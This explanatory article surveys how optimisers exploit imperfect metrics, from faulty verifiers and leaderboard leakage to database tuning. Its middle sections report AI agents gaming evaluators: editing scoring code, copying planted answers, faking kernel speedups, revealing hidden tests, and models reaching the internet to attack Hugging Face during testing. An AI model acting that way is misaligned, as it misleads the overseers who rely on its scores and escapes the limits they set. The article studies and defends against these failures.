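Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors mostly delay learning, although with one type of random error OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Systematically rejecting correct answers also did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

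Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did far more damage. Models trained with the "Certainly" fault opened their answers with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the verifier no longer distinguished right from wrong, and the models stopped learning. Models trained with the "python" fault wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented output. The training therefore rewarded a habit that gave wrong answers, and the models lost the ability they had started with.

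The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. One faulty verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model. The outcome also depended on the model. A third model, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did not affect it.

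Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the models that would otherwise have stopped improving, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. The researchers deliberately introduced all these faults and used a single type of task, so the results show the effects systematic errors can have, but not how common those effects are.

Random errors did little damage here because training combined about 128,000 rewards, and many of the errors cancelled out. They cannot cancel out in a loop that keeps the highest single score, which is how noise produced the false gain of 12.5%.

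*POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces averaging into such a search, in this case for prompts and programs that a language model writes. It keeps earlier candidates in memory with their average scores. In each round it selects the candidates with the best averages, tests them on a new random batch of tasks and updates the averages. The language model then proposes new candidates, which POLCA tests on the same batch. A lucky candidate's average falls as more results arrive, and an unlucky one can still recover. POLCA also discards proposals that closely resemble earlier ones, so it has fewer candidates to re-test.

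Ren and colleagues prove that a version of this method eventually spends most of its tests on candidates close to the best possible. The number of extra tests that noise requires grows with σ²/γ², where σ is the noise and γ is the improvement the language model can reliably make. Halving γ therefore quadruples that number. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed chance of improving any candidate not already near the top. The researchers concede that this assumption may be unrealistic.

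They tested POLCA on prompts for a customer-service agent that handles retail requests. Each method tuned its prompt on ten tasks, and the researchers then tried the prompts on 105 others:

| Prompt | Success on the 10 tuning tasks | Success on the other 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 39.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| GEPA | 55.7% | 41.7% |
| POLCA | 57.5% | 42.5% |

OpenEvolve and GEPA are rival optimisers. POLCA's prompt had the highest success rate in both columns, but it beat the original prompt by 22.7 points on the ten tuning tasks and by only 3.3 on the other tasks. OpenEvolve's prompt gained much less on the tuning tasks and finished 0.3 points behind POLCA's on the others. Averaging had given POLCA an accurate score for the tuning tasks, but much of the improvement on them did not carry over to the others.

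### How repeated feedback leaks a test

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a holdout, a set of examples they do not train on. The first score on a holdout is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data. If that score influences the next candidate, the new candidate is not independent of the holdout, and later scores can be too high.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much information can leak this way. In its example, contest participants predict hidden yes-or-no labels, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A participant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority answer for each label. The sets it keeps agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

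With 4,000 hidden labels, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 52.6%, because of the optimiser's curse. A majority vote among the submissions that scored above 50% would raise the score to about 61%, but it would still be right only half the time on new labels. This false gain can grow roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

Researchers can leak a holdout without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, mention ordinary practices such as tuning a model's settings, choosing its input variables and deciding when to stop training. They propose an algorithm called *Thresholdout*, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each candidate, it works as follows:

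1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

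The noise limits each holdout example's influence on the answers, so the analyst cannot gradually fit a candidate to those examples. With high probability, holdout scores stay close to the true values even when each candidate depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. However, the answers are less precise, and the analyst may lose access to the holdout.

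Blum and Hardt's own method, the *Ladder*, is simpler. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a participant can see only about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make, so the random-guess attack gains very little.

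The Ladder guarantees that the error in the best reported score grows no faster than about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With n = 4,000 labels, an increase from k = 10 to k = 1,000 submissions raises this bound by about 13%, while √(k/n) becomes ten times as large. However, participants get no credit for improvements smaller than the margin. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does not disrupt an ordinary leaderboard, but provides little evidence about how often contests need it.

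Blum and Hardt also suggest why overfitting to a holdout is often mild in practice. People who use the holdout only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last one are already following the Ladder's rule. A keep-or-revert loop is similar, but to follow the rule it must also require a minimum improvement and hide the exact scores from the optimiser. Karpathy's autoresearch does neither, since its agent sees val_bpb after every run and keeps any improvement, however small.

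*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A team of ten agents that each receive their own feedback and share it would therefore need about ten times as much test data for the same guarantee. Giving the team a single Ladder, with one shared best score, avoids this increase.

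The simplest protection is a second holdout that nobody uses until the search is over. Kaggle ranks the final entries in its contests on such a set. The website's operators could do the same with an hour of traffic recorded on another day. If the chosen settings fail on that hour and the operators resume tuning, they will need a new recording for the next final check.

### Outside changes and changes the optimiser causes

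A fresh recording shows how a candidate performs on traffic the optimiser has not seen, but the traffic may change later. Machine-learning researchers call this *concept drift*. For example, a shop's visitors may switch from computers to phones, or its database may grow too large to fit in memory. A setting that was best in spring can then be worse than the baseline by autumn, even though it was measured correctly.

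An optimiser can also change the conditions itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges borrowers more interest when it predicts a high risk of default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point in the bank's forecast adds half a point to the true default rate. The bank forecasts 10% and sees 15% default. It raises the forecast to 15% and sees 17.5%, then raises it to 17.5% and sees 18.75%. Eventually the forecast and the default rate both settle at 20%. If each point in the forecast instead added 1.2 points, the default rate would go from 22% to 36% to 54% and keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

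Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for repeated retraining to settle. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data the previous model produced. The process settles at a single point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. If the bank measures its loss as the squared error of the forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the multiplier is at most ε. The process therefore settles when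 ε is 0.5, but the condition fails when ε is 1.2.

If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. Suppose a navigation app sends every driver down a road whenever it predicts the road will be clear. The road fills up, so the retrained app predicts a jam and sends everyone elsewhere. The road empties, and the next version predicts it will be clear. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

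Even when retraining settles, the result may be poor. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together if the model's effect on the data is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without such limits, the only stable model can be the worst one available. The metric may also fail to measure the harm. In the bank example, the forecast ends up perfectly accurate, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest interest rate.

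The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes outside drift. In practice, the model and outside events can change the data at the same time. A bank that retrained every month would need four months to bring its forecast within one percentage point of 20%, and a recession during that time would change the value at which the forecast settles.

Software settings usually face only outside drift, since a database does not adapt to being tuned. Prices and recommendations face both drift and customers' reactions to them. Comparing the new version with a random group kept on the old one only partly separates these effects, because a small trial can miss a reaction that depends on how many people use the new version. For example, if only 1% of drivers follow a navigation app, the road it recommends will stay clear during the trial and fill up only when everyone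 has the app.

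## How the strength and reach of the optimiser change the risk

A metric can be safe with one optimiser and unsafe with another. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) asked AI agents to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. A script calculated each score, and a separate agent looked for programs that exploited the script instead of packing the circles better.

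The agents ran on two OpenAI models with the same task, evaluator and budget of 40 million tokens. The separate agent flagged 7.8% of the candidates from the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when that model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of about 376 candidates from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. In runs without the separate agent's check, the stronger model's top score exceeded 10 billion. The exact rates are uncertain, because the flags are one model's judgements and each setting had only two runs. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference by examining the metric.

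An optimiser's *strength* is how hard it searches for high scores. Its *reach* is what it can change, which determines the search space. Both affect whether the premises of the safety argument hold.

### Overoptimisation curves

Much of the early evidence on optimiser strength came from training chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers for a proxy's score while also recording the gold score.

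They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score R was close to

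R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α makes the early gains bigger, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers generated (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
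| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The average proxy score rises in every row, so someone who saw only that score could not tell that the answers had begun to get worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much optimisation to allow for a given number of comparisons.

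These curves apply only partly to computed metrics. A reward model learns from examples, and its errors grow as the answers become less like those examples. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline. A timer or a cloud bill doesn't learn from examples, and its errors often affect only particular candidates, such as a program that recognises the test. The true value may therefore follow the score for a hundred candidates and then drop sharply at the next. The metric val_bpb is more like a reward model, because a long search can gradually overfit the validation text.

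When Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This reassuring result probably does not transfer to coding agents, because the models could only write answers and the researchers considered them too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of this.

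### Errors with heavy tails

When errors follow a bell curve, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law only shrinks the gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can leave no gain. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The largest of many such errors can be far bigger than the rest.

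Suppose V and X are independent, and the tail of X is both heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

As the required score t rises, the candidates that reach it become no better on average than candidates chosen without looking at the score. But if the errors have a sufficiently light tail and the value V has no upper limit, the average value of the selected candidates grows without limit.

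For example, suppose a candidate's score is its true value V plus an error X, and V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X follows the same curve, candidates that score at least 10 have an average true value of about 5.1, and those that score at least 20 average about 10. If X is instead always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x², the averages are about 0.2 and 0.1, so the stricter requirement selects slightly worse candidates. In that case, a score of at least 20 nearly always comes from a very large error, because such errors are much more common than exceptional values of V.

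Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. If the metric overrates just one in 100,000 of a model's answers by a million points, the model's average score rises by 10 although its behaviour has hardly changed. They prove that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one.

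Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models appeared to have light tails, which suggests that the models' errors do too. But the favourable results also require the error to be independent of the true value, and they think real reward models violate this condition.

Metrics with no upper limit, such as speedup, are more exposed to gaming. The false ReLU kernel recorded a speedup of 374, while valid kernels usually score between 1 and 2.

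Kwa and colleagues suggest using a bounded score. In the circle problem, the circles' areas cannot add up to more than 1, so no valid packing can score above √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 from the runs without an audit, the stronger model's best remaining score was 2.63599, equal to its best with the audit. A limit like this removes only impossible scores, so it would not have caught the faulty kernel with the plausible 1.74-fold speedup.

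### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a rule for stopping an optimiser before the true reward falls. They created many small simulated environments, each with a true reward and several proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They explain this geometrically. As in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, each policy is a point in a space of action frequencies, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then continues along that face, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Each step along the face raises the proxy by only cos φ times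 as much as before.

In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies on the other side of the proxy's, so it makes an angle of φ + θ with the optimiser's path. The true reward falls when this angle exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ < sin θ. The optimiser should therefore stop when

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of increase).

If the operators believe that θ is at most 30°, they should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate, because sin 30° is 0.5.

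The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as the reward might fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even if the true reward is still rising.

The guarantee requires a correct upper limit on the angle θ. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the rule may offer no protection. Operators can estimate the angle if they have a separate way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement. The rule also assumes that the proxy rises more slowly as optimisation continues. If it doesn't, the optimiser may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the true reward still won't fall.

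The formula is hard to apply to an agent that edits programs, because programs have no obvious measure of distance and a one-line edit can change everything a program does. Neth's advice to stop when things get worse avoids this problem, but it only works if operators can observe the true value.

### Choosing from the top fraction

Operators can also weaken the search by not always choosing the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, called *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash.

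Quantilization starts with a base distribution, such as the settings a careful engineer might choose. *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of this distribution, ranked by expected score. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

Let D(a) be the probability that the engineer chooses action a, and let c(a) be the harm that a would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a with probability D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and with probability zero if it is well below the cut-off. An action exactly at the cut-off may get something in between. No action's probability exceeds D(a)/q, so

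expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the engineer's expected harm.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the engineer's. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose an engineer would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 settings for the website, and their measured gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. One setting corrupts the database, a loss of 1,000 points that the metric does not record. In the worst case, this setting also has the highest score:

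| Choose at random from | Average measured gain | Chance of corruption | Expected harm | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 5.0 | 0.1% | 1 | 4.0 |
| Top half | 7.5 | 0.2% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 | 1% | 10 | −0.5 |
| Highest score only | 10.0 | 100% | 1,000 | −990 |

Choosing from the top half is better than ignoring the scores or maximising them. In practice, the operators would not know the size or probability of the harm, so they could not calculate the best q.

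The bound is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. *when to use quantilization* argues that people may leave some failures out of a reward function, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends quantilization when it is easy to specify a safe policy but hard to say anything about the harm. An AI agent may not provide a safe policy. If half of its proposals exploit the evaluator, choosing from the top half could select an exploit every time.

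Repeating the selection also weakens the guarantee. A loop that selects from the top half in each of ten rounds can make a harmful sequence of choices 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Collecting candidates from the base distribution and selecting once at the end is safer. Best-of-n sampling makes any candidate at most n times as likely, so trying fewer candidates also limits the expected harm.

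*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks at random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. It loses little true reward this way if only a small fraction of the states are corrupt.

### What the optimiser can reach

The website's operators could let an optimiser choose from seven cache sizes, rewrite the function that manages the cache, or use the whole test machine. The metric is the same in all three cases, but the score can mislead in different ways. With seven sizes, the operators can test every candidate themselves. An agent that can rewrite the function could make it recognise the recorded requests and return stored answers. An agent with access to the whole machine might also change the script that measures response time.

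NIST, the US standards agency, warned in late 2025 that being able to run code gives agents many new ways to find unintended solutions. It treats this as a measurement problem. If a solution violates the evaluator's intent, the score is misleading, whether or not the agent understood that intent.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often agents with such tools take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The agents had to process data, investigate logs, speed up programs or reconstruct damaged datasets. Some copied answers from files the benchmark had left within reach, invented intermediate results, or changed the code that measured them. Each task had a standard version and a hard version, which offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work:

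| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
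| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for every model. The median honest solution needed 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that agents exploit the evaluator when honest work becomes difficult relative to the shortcut. A test on easy tasks may therefore underestimate the risk on hard ones.

Training also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, and its rate on the standard tasks was 13.3 percentage points higher than V3's. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

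Other tests give much higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two language models to judge whether an agent's improvement was genuine. Some agents also received a rule about validation in their instructions:

| Agent | Hacking rate, basic instructions | Hacking rate, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 73.9% | 65.0% |
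| Gemini Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 60.2% | 54.0% |

One Claude Opus model has the highest hacking rate here, while another had one of the lowest in Thaman's benchmark. The model versions, tasks and scoring methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast shows that operators cannot assume a hacking rate from one benchmark applies to their own loop.

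Stronger models do not always hack more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, finds mixed evidence. Two of the studies it covers found that more capable models generally hacked more, though each found exceptions among one developer's models. Another study found the opposite. There is more consistent evidence that models' hacking methods have become more sophisticated.

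Rogero also describes agents that looked for another route when operators blocked a shortcut. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got onto the internet and attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. The models reached a much larger search space than the operators had intended.

### Protecting the evaluator

The most direct protection is to calculate the score with code that the optimiser cannot change. Atinafu and Cohen tested this on three machine-learning tasks in *RewardHackingAgents* (2026). They ran scripted attacks to see what was possible, and ordinary agents to see what they did without instructions to cheat. In some runs, they scored the work with a clean copy of the evaluator kept outside the agent's workspace. In others, they blocked access to the test data during training.

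| Protection | Scripted attack changed the score | Scripted attack read test data | Ordinary agents changed the evaluator's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, but the scripted attacks show that a clean evaluator would not have stopped them if they had. The 50% figure is not a general estimate, because the agents used two small models and Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation code as an attempt, which could include clumsy edits. Using the clean evaluator increased the ordinary agents' median running time by about 25% to 31%.

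Thaman measured four protections separately and together, averaged over all models and tasks:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected evaluator with strict checks on its input | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The protections blocked different exploits, so they worked much better together. They barely affected the share of tasks the agents completed, which was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with all four.

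An exploit rate of 0.8% can still be too high for an unattended loop. Across 100 independent overnight runs, it would give a 55% chance of at least one exploit, and the loop would keep that exploit if it produced the best score. Thaman describes the measured rates as lower bounds, since the logs may miss some exploits. Thaman also expects fixed protections to help less as models improve.

Protecting the evaluator doesn't make its metric valid. *BenchShield* (2026), a system that monitors the boundary around an evaluation, acknowledges that an agent can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success. The false ReLU kernel exploited such a definition without touching the evaluator.

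#### Parameters set at run time

If an agent must be able to edit most of a program, the evaluator can overwrite the critical parts just before each run. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built an environment that does this for the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. The environment sets the training data, validation data and validation sequence length, and replaces the agent's loss function with its own, so an agent cannot lower its reported loss by redefining the loss.

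The protection also prevents legitimate improvements to the loss function, which Jin and colleagues accept as a necessary trade-off. They did not compare hacking rates with and without the protection, so its effect on hacking is unknown. It covers only the parameters that the designers thought to fix, and it does not stop a candidate from winning through a lucky run.

#### Hidden tests

Hidden tests can catch programs that work only on the examples an agent has seen, as the extra input distributions did in KernelBench-Verified. But agents may take more shortcuts when they can't check their own work. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. The exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose results the agents couldn't verify.

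The tests must also stay hidden. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Even an honest agent gradually learns about the tests if it sees its score after every attempt.

#### Auditing the winners

An audit examines how a candidate achieved its score, so it can catch an exploit that no test anticipated. Ishibashi and colleagues audited candidates before the optimiser could build on them, which stops an exploit from spreading to later candidates. But the audits used part of the token budget. Without access to the database of past attempts, the weaker model, which produced no detected hacks, reached 2.63586 without audits and 2.62721 with them.

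Auditing only the candidates that people intend to use would take less work, but the search might improve an exploit for hours before anyone noticed. An auditor that relies on an agent's written reasoning will also miss some exploits. Among the models in Thaman's benchmark that showed their reasoning, 28% of exploits had no explicit rationale.

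## Database tuning

Conventional database tuners can change far less than coding agents can. They choose values for a fixed list of settings, cannot edit the database program or the script that scores it, and optimise a simple quantity such as transactions per second. A few settings on a typical list still raise the score by removing protection against data loss, even though a computable metric should be as safe here as anywhere.

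### Knobs and how a tuner searches them

A database management system such as PostgreSQL, MySQL or Oracle has hundreds of settings, called *knobs*. In *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, Van Aken (2021) divides them into three kinds. Resource knobs set limits, such as how much memory the database may use to cache table data. Policy knobs control behaviour, such as whether the database compresses its log. Location knobs hold file paths and network ports.

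Tuning knobs one at a time can lower performance, because the best value of one often depends on another. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two PostgreSQL knobs, one for the size of the cache and one for how gradually the database writes changed data to disk. Combining the values that worked best when each knob was tuned alone cut throughput by 13.4% compared with the default settings, while tuning the two knobs jointly raised it by 35.2%.

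OtterTune, a tuner developed at Carnegie Mellon University and later offered by a company of the same name, searches many knobs at once. Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, describe its original method:

1. OtterTune runs the workload and collects the score along with the database's internal measurements, of which Oracle has more than 3,900.
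2. It groups measurements that rise and fall together and keeps one from each group.
3. It ranks the knobs by their influence on the score. For this it uses Lasso, a form of regression that starts with a penalty so heavy that no knob enters the model and then relaxes it. The knobs that enter first matter most.
4. It finds the earlier workload that most resembles the current one and reuses its data.
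5. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each configuration a predicted score y and an uncertainty u.
6. It looks for the configuration with the highest y + u, tests it and adds the result to the data.

Suppose the model predicts 1,000 transactions per second for configuration A, with an uncertainty of 50, and 950 for B, with an uncertainty of 200. OtterTune tests B because its prediction plus its uncertainty is 1,150, compared with 1,050 for A. The test reduces the uncertainty about B, so if the result is poor, OtterTune tries other configurations.

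### Flushing to disk at commit

When a customer pays in an online shop, the database *commits* the transaction and confirms it to the shop's software. With the usual safe settings, the database first records the change in a log and flushes the log, which means waiting until the record has reached the disk. If the power then fails, the database reads the log when it restarts and recovers the payment. Without the flush, the record may exist only in memory, and a power cut would then erase a payment that the shop had already confirmed to the customer.

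Waiting for each flush to storage limits throughput. On the network storage in Van Aken and colleagues' study, a write took about 8.3 milliseconds. At that speed, a program that commits one transaction after another can complete at most 120 per second, however fast the processor is. Databases can share one wait among several users' transactions by flushing them together, but skipping the flush removes the wait altogether. A tuner that can turn off the flush will soon measure higher throughput without it.

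OtterTune therefore does not let its algorithms change certain knobs. Van Aken gives four examples:

| Knob | Database | What it does | Risk of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fsync` | PostgreSQL | Makes sure updates physically reach the disk | Unrecoverable corruption after a crash or power cut |
| `full_page_writes` | PostgreSQL | Logs a full copy of a page when it first changes after a checkpoint | Unrecoverable or silent corruption |
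| `innodb_doublewrite` | MySQL | Keeps a second copy of pages while writing them | Damaged data |
| `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit` | MySQL | Flushes the log at every commit | Lost transactions |

The second and third knobs guard against a crash halfway through writing a page. Such a crash leaves a mixture of old and new data in the page on disk, and the database can use the complete copy to repair the page.

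Van Aken bars these knobs because the algorithm can measure the extra speed but not the harm from losing data, so "a human has to make that value judgment." That judgment depends on the data. A site that counts page views might risk losing a second's worth of counts to run faster, but a bank could not take that risk with payments.

Even a measured rate of lost transactions could mislead. Suppose a MySQL database handles 1,000 transactions per second, flushes its log once a second instead of at every commit, and crashes once a year. It loses up to 1,000 of about 31.5 billion transactions a year, a share too small to show up in any average, but each one may be somebody's payment. A normal tuning run would record no loss, because the machine doesn't crash during the test. The metric therefore omits durability, the survival of committed data after a crash. In theory, an optimiser will sacrifice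 an omitted feature like this one, because it competes with throughput for disk time.

OtterTune also excludes location knobs from tuning and limits the range of others so that it doesn't, for example, allocate more memory than the machine has. Users can exclude more knobs. Experts can review a few hundred documented knobs in advance, but they still have to recognise every dangerous one, and Van Aken's article reports no test of whether OtterTune's list of excluded knobs is complete.

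### A field study at Société Générale

In 2020, Van Aken and colleagues tried OtterTune at the French bank Société Générale. The workload came from the bank's internal system for tracking IT problems, which ran on an Oracle database of about 1.1 terabytes. The bank's administrators had already tuned the database by hand, so the baseline was hard to beat.

OtterTune tried to minimise DB Time, the total time Oracle spends processing users' requests. In each iteration, it restarted a copy of the database, restored its data, replayed ten minutes of recorded activity (about 230,000 queries) and chose the next configuration. A session had 150 iterations and took three to five days.

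The researchers compared several search algorithms, including the Gaussian process, a neural network and a reinforcement-learning method called DDPG, with a form of random sampling. They ran three sessions with each and reported the best configuration:

| Knobs tuned | Neural network | Gaussian process | DDPG | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chosen by an administrator | 45% | Over 35% | Over 35% | Over 35% |
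| 40 chosen by an administrator | 40% | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 chosen by OtterTune | About 40% | 26% | 19% | About 40% |
| 20 chosen by OtterTune | 15% | 27% | No gain | Under 10% |

The percentages are reductions in DB Time relative to the bank's own configuration. Reporting the best of three sessions slightly overstates the results because of the optimiser's curse, but the researchers ran every final configuration nine more times, so a single lucky measurement cannot explain them.

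Three knobs accounted for much of the gain. Two set the sizes of memory caches, and the third selected a newer version of Oracle's query planner, which decides how to carry out each query. None of the three weakens protection against a crash. Adding more knobs often made the results worse, because 150 iterations were too few to search the larger space. The top gain therefore did not depend on tuning many knobs, so it is easier to justify leaving out dangerous ones.

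#### Fourfold variation with nothing changed

The researchers also ran the same workload with the bank's standard configuration once a week for six months. DB Time on a single virtual machine varied by up to a factor of four. They attribute this to delays in the shared storage, which other users can slow down.

A tuner that compared scores from different weeks could easily count such a change as an improvement. Van Aken and colleagues therefore tested all the final configurations and the bank's own configuration in sequence, three times on each of three machines. They took the median for each machine and averaged the three medians. This made the final comparison fairer but did not remove the noise from the search. They partly blame unusually noisy storage in August 2020 for the poor results with the 20 knobs OtterTune chose.

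#### Runs that the score misrepresented

With a bad configuration, the ten-minute recording could take several hours to replay, so the researchers stopped any run after 45 minutes. The cutoff made the slowest configurations look better than they were, because DB Time adds up the time spent on requests and a run that stops early has processed fewer of them.

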